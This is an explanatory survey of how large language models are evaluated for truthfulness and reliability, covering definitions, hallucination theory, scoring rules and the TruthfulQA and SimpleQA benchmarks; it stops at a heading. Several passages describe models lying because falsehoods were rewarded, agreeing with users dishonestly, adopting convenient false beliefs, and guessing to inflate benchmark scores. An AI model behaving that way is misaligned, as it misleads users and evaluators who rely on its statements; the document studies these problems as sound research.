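# Truthfulness and reliability as evaluation targets for large language models

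## What truthfulness and reliability mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People use these models to look up facts, draft reports and answer customers, and researchers judge them on truthfulness and reliability, among other properties. A truthful model does not state falsehoods. A reliable model is one that users can depend on, which can mean that it is right when it answers, that it gives the same answer when asked the same question again, or that its mistakes come with some warning. Both properties are distinct from fluency, because a model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one.

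A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to what people wrote in a very large body of text. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which changes the probabilities but not the procedure. No step in the procedure compares the sentence with the world, although the model may well carry information about which statements are true, and that information may influence its predictions.

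A language model often produces true statements because people often write true things. Where people repeat an error, the model tends to repeat it too. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), a paper on the standards that AI speech should meet, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which would repeat the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. This is an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. The TruthfulQA benchmark consists of questions that invite such answers. Instructing GPT-3 to answer accurately reduced the problem considerably but did not remove it. A system that searches the web before answering has better material to work from, but the model still processes the retrieved pages as more text to continue.

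### Truthfulness, honesty, negligence and lies

Evans and colleagues set out their main terms as conditions on every statement S:

- A system is *truthful* if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is *honest* if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is *undeluded* if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

An honest and undeluded system is therefore also truthful. "Believes" is shorthand here for the more cautious "represents as true". Evans and colleagues take no strong position on what it means for a model to believe something, but they expect a good account to pick out beliefs that predict how the system behaves where it acts competently, and that correspond to the computations behind that behaviour.

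Suppose a model represents the false sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. If it states this to a user, it is honest but untruthful. If it instead states that Canberra is the capital, perhaps because the user has just said so and training rewarded agreement, its statement is true but the model is dishonest. A dishonest model is very unlikely to keep being right by luck over thousands of statements. Evans and colleagues regard a fully truthful system as almost guaranteed to be honest, while an honest system can be wrong about many things.

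Evans and colleagues deliberately use a narrow notion of truthfulness. It ignores why a system made a statement and how a listener interpreted it, and it almost always allows the system to stay silent. They also want systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, speak clearly, and be open about the limits of their knowledge, but they doubt that anyone could write a precise standard for this broader truthfulness.

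Even the narrow notion needs adjusting before evaluators can apply it, because often nobody knows whether a statement is false. Evans and colleagues therefore aim their standard at *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false" and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The threshold varies with context. A statement that is more likely true than not can still be unacceptable if the system makes it with far too much confidence. Suppose a model names as the current minister someone who resigned after the model's training data ended. The falsehood is not negligent if the model had no access to newer information, but it plausibly is if the model had a search tool and did not use it.

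A *lie*, in their usage, is a false statement that a selection process has favoured because it benefits the speaker, with little or no pressure towards truth. A sales system trained on completed purchases would lie in this sense if its false claims about a product survived training because they sold the product. The definition does not require that anyone intended this or that the system has beliefs. In ordinary speech, by contrast, a liar does not believe what he says. Experiments that measure honesty stay closer to the ordinary meaning and compare a model's statement with a separate measurement of what the model represents as true.

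Evans and colleagues put truthfulness ahead of honesty, in large part because an outsider can check it. An evaluator can judge truthfulness by comparing a statement with the facts, but judging honesty requires looking inside the system for its beliefs, and a developer could evade a charge of dishonesty by building a system in which nobody can find any. A standard of truthfulness also makes responsibility easier to assign. If a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false, the company has misled the public although she has not lied. A network of interacting AI systems could similarly mislead people without any identifiable liar, but its output can still be held to a standard of truthfulness.

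Their third argument concerns incentives. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for some useful falsehood, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. A developer could even induce such a belief on purpose. Enforcing honesty alone would not prevent either case, although they accept that certificates of honesty could form one part of a wider standard.

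The preference for truthfulness has drawbacks. The largest, which Evans and colleagues acknowledge, is that somebody has to decide what is true. Every mechanism for deciding will make errors, and political interests could capture it and use it for censorship or propaganda. Another drawback for evaluators is that a count of false statements does not distinguish a model that lacks a piece of knowledge from one that has it and states the opposite, and the two problems need different fixes. But on settled questions of fact, an answer key is much easier to obtain than a dependable measure of a model's beliefs, which is a good practical reason to begin with truthfulness.

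### Three senses of reliability

Evans and colleagues note that a system that never makes a statement satisfies the definition of truthfulness. They want developers to raise both the probability that what a system states is true and the probability that it would state any given truth if asked. An evaluator who counts falsehoods therefore also has to report coverage, the share of questions the model attempts. Each abstention, such as "I don't know", prevents a possible error but also removes a chance to be useful.

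Selective accuracy is the share of attempted answers that are correct. A model that attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 of them right has a coverage of 60% and a selective accuracy of 90%. People often mean something like this when they call a reference book reliable. They expect what it contains to be right but do not expect it to contain everything.

A consistent model gives materially the same answer, or succeeds equally often, when someone repeats or rewords the question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. It describes an airline's agent that approves a refund on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two, with the same request and policy each time. One source of such variation is randomness in picking the next token.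 Turning that randomness off does not guarantee identical runs, because rounding in the arithmetic and the load on shared servers can also change which token is picked.

A model fails predictably when a user can tell, in advance or at least at the time, where it is likely to be wrong. The usual signal is the model's stated confidence, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a team that lets an agent block changes to the team's software whenever the agent reports more than 85% confidence that it has found a bug. The team then discovers that findings with 90% confidence are correct only 55% of the time. The agent may still find many real bugs, but the team can't use its stated confidence to decide when to block a change.

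Agents with the same average accuracy can still differ in these senses of reliability. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks may succeed on the same 60% every time, or it may have a 60% chance on each task whenever it runs. In the first case, a developer can identify the tasks the agent fails and send them to a person, which isn't possible in the second case because the failures vary from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat reliability as independent of capability. They divide it into consistency, robustness to changed conditions (including reworded instructions), predictability, and safety, by which they mean only how much damage failures do. They do not include selective accuracy.

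A model that was always right would also be consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence every time, so it would need no separate work on reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but argue that such work is still needed because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their argument seems sound as long as models make a significant number of errors. They also acknowledge that more consistency is not always better, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every day would not be very useful.

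### The engineering definition

Engineers defined reliability long before language models existed. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter in the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". NIST takes this wording from a specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It defines two related terms separately, accuracy as closeness to true values or to values that people accept as true, and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under varied circumstances.

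The meaning of the engineering definition depends on how the words "as required" are read. NIST reads them broadly and describes reliability as a goal for the overall correctness of a system's operation over its lifetime, which is close to being right when it answers. ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), an outline that a working group circulated for comment, reads them narrowly and states that reliability assessment "does not determine whether an AI output is factually correct". It adopts the definition in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", which is closest to consistency. The question remains open because the specification of the same title as the outline was still a working draft in June 2026, and NIST is revising its framework.

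In one case from the outline, a company builds a product on a commercial language model and always uses the latest version because newer versions do better in its field. One update changes the form of the output, and the product stops working. This is a reliability failure in the narrow sense, even though the model may have become more accurate.

The classical definition also assumes an agreed notion of failure, a known pattern of use and stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are ill-defined for agents built on language models, which can encounter almost any instruction or web page and can reach a correct result in an unsafe way. They offer their own measures as a working substitute until the field agrees on these foundations. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), by contrast, consider a claim of reliability valid only if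 it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. That evidence may no longer hold when the developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool.

Pan and colleagues also define the required function as more than producing a correct output. They count a right answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count an abstention as a success if the system has detected that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. Abstention can therefore improve a system's record on reliability as well as truthfulness, provided the system abstains for one of these reasons.

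"Reliability" therefore means different things in different fields. Standards engineers usually mean failure-free operation over time, which includes true answers only if the requirements call for them. Researchers who study agents tend to mean consistency and predictable failure. People who build question-and-answer tests may well mean selective accuracy.

### Reliability of a test and reliability of a model

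Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits, uses "reliability" in another sense, as a property of a measurement. A reliable test gives much the same score when repeated under the same conditions. Validity is the degree to which a test measures the right thing, and construct validity is the degree to which it measures the property it is named after. A test of "truthfulness" that in fact rewards long and confident answers could return the same scores every week and still lack construct validity.

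The reliability of a test is easily confused with the reliability of a model. A fixed set of questions with a mechanical marking rule gives identical marks to identical transcripts, however erratic the model that produced them. Conversely, a grader who marks the same answer right one day and wrong the next will make a perfectly consistent model look inconsistent. NIST's vocabulary adds to the risk of confusion because "valid and reliable" comes first in its list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, where both words describe the system rather than a test. "Valid" there means that there is objective evidence that the system meets the requirements of its intended use.

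A repeatable test can still mislead if its answer key is wrong. ISO/IEC's terminology standard warns that "ground truth", the label that a dataset assigns to an item, need not match the real world. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26 tasks, measured accuracy rose significantly and the agents' confidence matched their results better. If the key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will look overconfident every time the test runs.

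### Four models and one question

Suppose an evaluator with a correct answer key asks four models for the capital of Australia, ten times each. The first model always replies Canberra, and the second always replies Sydney. The third replies Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The fourth always says it does not know. The simplest measure of consistency is the number of times a model gives its most common reply.

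| Model | False statements | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Most common reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Always wrong in the same way | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0% | 10 of 10 |
| Right seven times | 3 of 10 | 100% | 70% | 7 of 10 |
| Always abstaining | 0 of 10 | 0% | undefined | 10 of 10 |

Consistency does not imply truthfulness, since the model that always replies Sydney is perfectly consistent but makes only false statements. The model that always abstains is perfectly truthful and consistent, but users learn nothing from it. Its selective accuracy is undefined because it never attempts an answer. Pan and colleagues would also have little reason to credit its abstentions unless the model lacked grounds for an answer.

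Truthfulness does not imply consistency either. Suppose the model that is right seven times out of ten instead abstains on the three runs it got wrong. It now states no falsehoods, and its selective accuracy rises to 100% while its coverage falls to 70%. A user who asks once still cannot know whether the model will answer. On a question with a single correct answer, a truthful model can be inconsistent in substance only by abstaining on some runs, because all the answers it does give must agree.

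Ten answers to one question, with no confidence attached, are little help in judging whether a model fails predictably, because a user needs some signal to predict a failure. If the model that is right seven times in ten reports 70% confidence on every run, its confidence matches its accuracy, but the user still can't tell a good run from a bad one. If it instead reported 90% on the runs where it is right and 30% on the others, the user could discard most of the errors. The model that always replies Sydney gives no such signal, but a single check reveals its error, and a developer can then send that question elsewhere. After that check, it is easier to guard against than the model that is usually right, even though it is the least truthful of the four.

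## Theory: why models state falsehoods and how scoring rewards guessing

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood or unsupported claim that a model produces. Some hallucinations are imitative falsehoods, but others have no obvious source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The model is unlikely to have copied all three from somewhere.

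The same researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, later revised their theory of such errors for *Nature*. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that learning to predict text leads to some false statements even if the text contains none. They also argue that most tests then reward a model for guessing, so developers who want high scores have little reason to stop it from guessing.

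### From writing text to judging it

The theorems concern base models, which have been through only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Pretraining is meant to produce a model whose output has the same statistical distribution as the text. Kalai and colleagues have to show that a model that comes close to this distribution will make errors. They can't show that every base model makes errors, because one that always replies "I don't know" or only copies passages from an error-free corpus never does, though neither comes close to the distribution of the text.

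The proof is a reduction, which shows that one task is at least as hard as another. Any language model can be used to classify texts as valid or invalid, and a model that classifies them badly must also generate errors.

Suppose we divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. We then build an imaginary sorting test. Half of its items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training distribution, and half are errors picked evenly at random. To sort an item, we look up the probability that the model gives it and label it valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

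error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The *error rate* is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- The *misclassification rate* is the share of items in the sorting test that get the wrong label.
- *|V|/|E|* is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors.
- *δ* is the calibration term. It takes all the texts that the model rates above the threshold and measures the gap between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

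The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. An error mislabeled "valid" makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. A valid text is mislabeled "error" when the model gives it a low probability, at most 1/|E|. If the model is calibrated, low-probability texts have about the same total probability under the model as in the training distribution. The valid texts among them account for at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| together, so errors must account for the rest of that total.

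The example of one person's birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the training distribution always answers the question with a date, but this person's birthday never appeared in the model's training sample. The model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 errors and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It misclassifies both valid replies and none of the errors, for a misclassification rate of 50%. Here δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

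If the model always replied "I don't know" instead, it would make no errors. But it would be miscalibrated, because it would put all its probability on a reply that never follows this question in the training distribution. δ would then be 1 and the bound would be below zero, so it would not rule out an error rate of zero.

The bound is also uninformative when sorting is easy, as it is for spelling, or when there are about as many valid replies as errors. On a true-or-false question the ratio |V|/|E| is at least 1, which cancels everything the misclassification rate can contribute. For questions with exactly one valid reply and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a different bound that needs no calibration term. They apply it to errors caused by a poor model rather than a missing fact, using trigram models, an old type that predicted each word from only the two words before it.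 Such a model cannot use the "She" or "He" at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time on an even mix of the two sentences.

Calibration in these theorems concerns the probabilities inside the model, not the confidence it states to a user. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining because, if it were not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. A small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that gave every text the same probability would satisfy it. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later training stage that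 rewards preferred answers.

### Facts that follow no pattern

The reduction does not show which facts are hard to sort. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses pet photographs as an example. An algorithm can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm could learn to label them with each pet's birthday, because nothing in the picture indicates the date.

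Kalai and colleagues model such cases as *arbitrary facts*. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from equally likely options and independently of the answers to other questions. "I don't know" also counts as a valid response. They define the *singleton rate* as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the data held ten statements of birthdays, eight of Einstein's and one for each of two other people. The singleton rate would be 2/10, or 20%, because the denominator counts statements rather than people.

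For N training examples, the theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of errors for any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate estimates how much the training data left out. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next item would be new. If many people's birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably do not appear at all. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that a model's output cannot depend on answers absent from its training data. We can therefore treat those answers as if they were picked at random after training, so the model cannot guess them better than chance.

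The predicted errors are therefore on facts the model never saw, not necessarily on the singletons, which it may have memorised. The supplement describes a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the options for the rest. With enough data, its error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate for all calibrated models.

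Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This summary is too strong for small datasets because the theorem includes a correction for sample size. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for a hundred million. Since pretraining uses enormous amounts of text, the summary is probably fair for common types of fact.

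Nearly all country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound is uninformative. Models rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026), which they say largely corroborates the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

References to books and articles do not fit this pattern, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Authors publicise their work, so a typical title appears on a personal page, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. The theorem allows this because it only sets a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the errors arise because a neural network stores titles less dependably than a database would.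 If so, the singleton rate alone can't predict how often a model will err in a given field. Only a calibrated base model with fewer errors than the bound allows would count against the theory.

The theorems also rest on assumptions that real training does not meet. Real corpora contain errors, facts can be worded in many ways, and users' questions do not follow the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect each of these departures to raise the error rate, so their minimum would still hold. But the theorem for arbitrary facts also assumes that facts are independent, which fits birthdays well but most other knowledge less well. Many real facts can be partly inferred from others, as when a person's name suggests a country of birth, and a model that exploits such patterns could err less often than the theorem implies.

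The theory also fits long answers poorly. It counts a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented. Kalai and colleagues accept that degrees of hallucination would be more natural here.

### Validity against breadth

A separate line of theory, on generation in the limit, reaches a related conclusion without probabilities of this kind. The main works are *Language Generation in the Limit* by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and *On the Limits of Language Generation* by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025). A generator sees more and more examples from an unknown language, which here means any set of valid strings, and has to produce new strings from it. *Breadth* is the ability to produce the full range of valid strings rather than a narrow selection. As Kalai and colleagues summarise these works,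 for broad classes of languages any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The second failure is known as mode collapse. (This literature calls the avoidance of invalid output "consistency", which has nothing to do with giving the same answer twice.)

The conflict arises because the generator receives only valid examples. Suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all but one, and the generator receives valid numbers one at a time. At any point, infinitely many numbers have not yet appeared. If 17 is among them, it may be the invalid number or it may appear later. A generator that can produce every unseen number can also produce the invalid one, if there is one, while excluding some unseen numbers risks excluding valid ones.

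Validity alone is easy to achieve in this example. The generator can always name a number larger than any it has seen, so if there is an invalid number, it will eventually name only numbers above it. But its output is then extremely narrow, as a language model's would be if it discussed only a few safe subjects.

Breadth plays much the same role here as calibration does in the theorems of Kalai and colleagues. Both require the model to go beyond what it has seen, which makes errors unavoidable. Breadth differs from coverage, since a model could attempt every question and still draw on a narrow range of answers. Giving the learner information about what is invalid can ease the conflict between breadth and avoiding errors. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Hanneke and others (2018) on an algorithm that queries a person or other judge about whether particular outputs are valid. It needs only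 a reasonable amount of data but is not computationally efficient.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues agree that training after pretraining has reduced hallucinations considerably, and they attribute those that remain to scoring. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model asked for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it names a random date, and no chance if it says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

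An error penalty changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p > L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues call this threshold t. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, three penalties give the following results:

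| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |

The model has the same knowledge in every row, and only the scoring changes what it should do. If it can only guess a birthday at random, any penalty above 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer makes abstaining the better choice, but discouraging educated guesses takes much larger penalties.

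A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t points, a test-taker should again answer only when its chance of being right is above t. An abstention reward of 0.75 is therefore equivalent to an error penalty of 3. (The preprint gives 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

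Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. But under its grading instructions, a fair answer that may contain hallucinations gets a 5 or 6 and an answer that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, so a fair answer with invented details could well score higher than "I don't know".

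This is good evidence that a developer who wants a high score should prefer a model that guesses, but weaker evidence that scoring is the main reason current models hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods with benchmark scores in mind. This is plausible, but a survey of scoring rules can't show how large the effect is. OpenAI itself says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations and are only part of the reason hallucinations persist.

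Confidence scores do not solve the problem on their own. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. In many uses it would be better to withhold such answers, particularly when users tend to ignore warnings.

### Open rubrics

Error penalties are an old idea, and several large examinations for people use or have used them. Choosing the penalty is difficult because some errors do more harm than others. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, while an invented capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous. OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks the outcomes, placing a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. If the penalty isn't stated in a test, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and a model whose caution suits one penalty will do badly under another.

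In a preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubric* questions, which state the scoring in the prompt. For example, the prompt might specify that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, so the model should abstain unless it is more than 75% likely to be right. With no penalty, the instruction would be to make a best guess. The evaluator asks the same questions under several penalties and checks whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call success on this test *behavioural calibration*. The model does not have to report a percentage, only to answer or abstain in line with its chance of being right.

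They propose adding these instructions to the main existing benchmarks rather than to specialised hallucination tests, because a model's reputation depends mostly on the main benchmarks. In their trial on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, open rubrics rewarded a method for reducing hallucinations that ordinary accuracy scores penalised.

Open rubrics make the scoring fair, but they test something slightly different from everyday behaviour. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could follow every stated penalty in a test and still guess freely when a user asks a plain question. A test without stated penalties is closer to normal use in this respect, although its designers have to decide how bad each kind of error is. Both kinds of test also tend to sort answers into correct, wrong and abstained, and an answer such as "probably in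 the autumn" doesn't fit well into any of these categories.

### The dispute over inevitability

Several papers claim that no language model can be free of hallucinations. The best-known argument is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). It treats a model as a computable function, meaning one that a computer program can carry out, and the truth as a function that gives exactly one correct output for each input. By the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, its output is wrong for at least one input.

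The proof is a diagonal argument, a technique that Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues list all the models in some family, at every stage of their training, and list all possible inputs. They then define the correct output for the first input to differ from the first model's output, the correct output for the second input to differ from the second model's output, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one input. If the correct output for each input instead differs from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs.

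The argument is valid, but its practical importance is doubtful. It shows that no single model could be right in every possible world. The proof does this by constructing the truth to defeat the models, but real facts, such as the capital of Australia, are not chosen that way. Its definition of hallucination is also broader than usual. Since only one output counts as correct, a model that replies "I don't know" generally counts as hallucinating, although it has stated no falsehood.

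Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a more concrete example, the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, so any model that must reply yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many programs. But this result assumes that the model cannot decline to answer. Mohsin and colleagues correctly remark that a refusal would reveal the model's incompleteness, but incompleteness is a limit on coverage rather than a failure of truthfulness.

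Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version of it. They object that an infinite set of inputs can still have a very small probability. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, yet hardly any user would notice. They prove that a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, given enough data of sufficient quality and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the trouble is caused by the data or the algorithm, not by limits on computability.

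That result depends heavily on the "sufficient quantity" condition and assumes nothing about the structure of language or truth. For arbitrary facts, the singleton rate roughly indicates how far a real dataset falls short of that quantity. The two theories are compatible because errors on unseen facts become rarer as the data grows to include them.

Kalai and colleagues argue against inevitability on the simpler ground that a model can abstain. Their preprint describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem implies that such a system must be badly calibrated in the sense of δ. They therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models, because later training can make calibration worse.

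The example refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but a database with a calculator is only somewhat more useful than a system that never answers. It can also easily identify which questions it can answer, because each one is either on its list or not. A general model has no such list, so to avoid falsehoods without refusing questions it could have answered, it needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right. OpenAI argues that making this estimate can be easier than answering correctly, since a small model that has learned no Māori can say "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to judge how likely its answer is to be correct. A capable model probably has to make this harder judgment for most questions. Search tools help by supplying missing facts, but when a search fails, the model must still either guess or abstain.

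## Tests with short answers and a fixed answer key

The simplest way to measure how often a model states falsehoods is to ask it questions with short, settled answers and compare its replies with an answer key. The test takes little enough work to repeat for every new model, and anyone who doubts a result can look up the fact. But the test's designers must choose the questions and decide how to count a reply such as "I don't know", and these choices can change which model scores highest.

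### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3's answer was that it can help.

Lin and colleagues tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 that they expected some people and models to get wrong, without trying them on GPT-3 first. GPT-3's score is low partly because of how they chose the questions, so it does not estimate how often the model stated falsehoods in ordinary use.

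Each answer received separate scores for truth and informativeness. "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. An answer is informative if it reduces the uncertainty the question raises. The standard of truth is literal, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even though an astrologer would accept it.

The best model was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged true answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, so well over half of its truthful answers were uninformative. Its answers to 42% of the questions were both false and informative, the combination most likely to deceive someone.

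The human baseline comes from one outsider, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each. This person's answers were truthful 94% of the time and both truthful and informative 87% of the time. A second outsider checked 100 pairs of reference answers and disagreed with the key on 7% of them. Lin and colleagues suspect that where the outsiders differed from the key, some of the mistakes were their own. Still, the test can't separate two models that both score above about 94%, because the differences between them could come from errors in the key.

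Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues had predicted this, since a larger model learns its training text better and should therefore reproduce popular errors more faithfully. Larger models did better on questions with the same syntax that did not touch on misconceptions, so the form of the questions was probably not the cause. Part of the explanation is that small models gave less informative answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied in effect that a mirror is reflective glass and that you can't see anything in a smashed one, while the largest gave the superstition about bad luck.

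This trend did not hold in *LLaMA* (2023), where Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported that truthfulness on the same test rose with size, from 33% for a model with 7 billion parameters to 57% for one with 65 billion. These models had also learned only to predict text, so such training does not always make larger models less truthful. Some of the later gains may reflect contamination, because the questions have been public since 2021.

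### SimpleQA and its revision

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but most model errors are of other kinds. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts. The people who wrote its 4,326 questions were told to choose facts with a single answer that would not change over time. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched.

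The questions also had to be difficult enough that at least one AI model failed each of them during screening, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Models therefore score lower on SimpleQA than they would on a random sample of factual questions.

A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues report selective accuracy and combine it with the share of all questions answered correctly in a single number, the F-score:

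F = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

A model that attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 40 right has an F-score of 80/160, or 50%. The F-score gives only a little credit for declining to answer. An extra guess raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, which is 25% in this example. This threshold is lower for weaker models, so a model with an F-score of 20% would gain from any guess with more than a 10% chance of being right.

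The key also contains mistakes. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer a sample of 1,000 questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the set was faulty. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), by Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reduced the full set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, corrected wrong answers and resolved conflicts between sources. They also rewrote the grading model's instructions and stated an acceptable range for many numerical answers. The revision is probably the better test, although Google is not neutral, since its own Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on it.

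Contradictory sources are a problem for anyone who writes an answer key. One SimpleQA question is about when the Bob Marley Museum opened. The key has 1986, but Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave 1987, drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that conflicted with one another. The start-up Oumi found this error when it ran the SimpleQA questions through Google search for the *New York Times*. The Decoder reports that the Overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had upgraded the model. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. A test that compares only the final answer with a key would not have detected that rise. Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and does not resemble what people search for. The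 first objection is consistent with the 3% estimate, but an error rate of that size could not explain most of the wrong answers in October.

### AA-Omniscience

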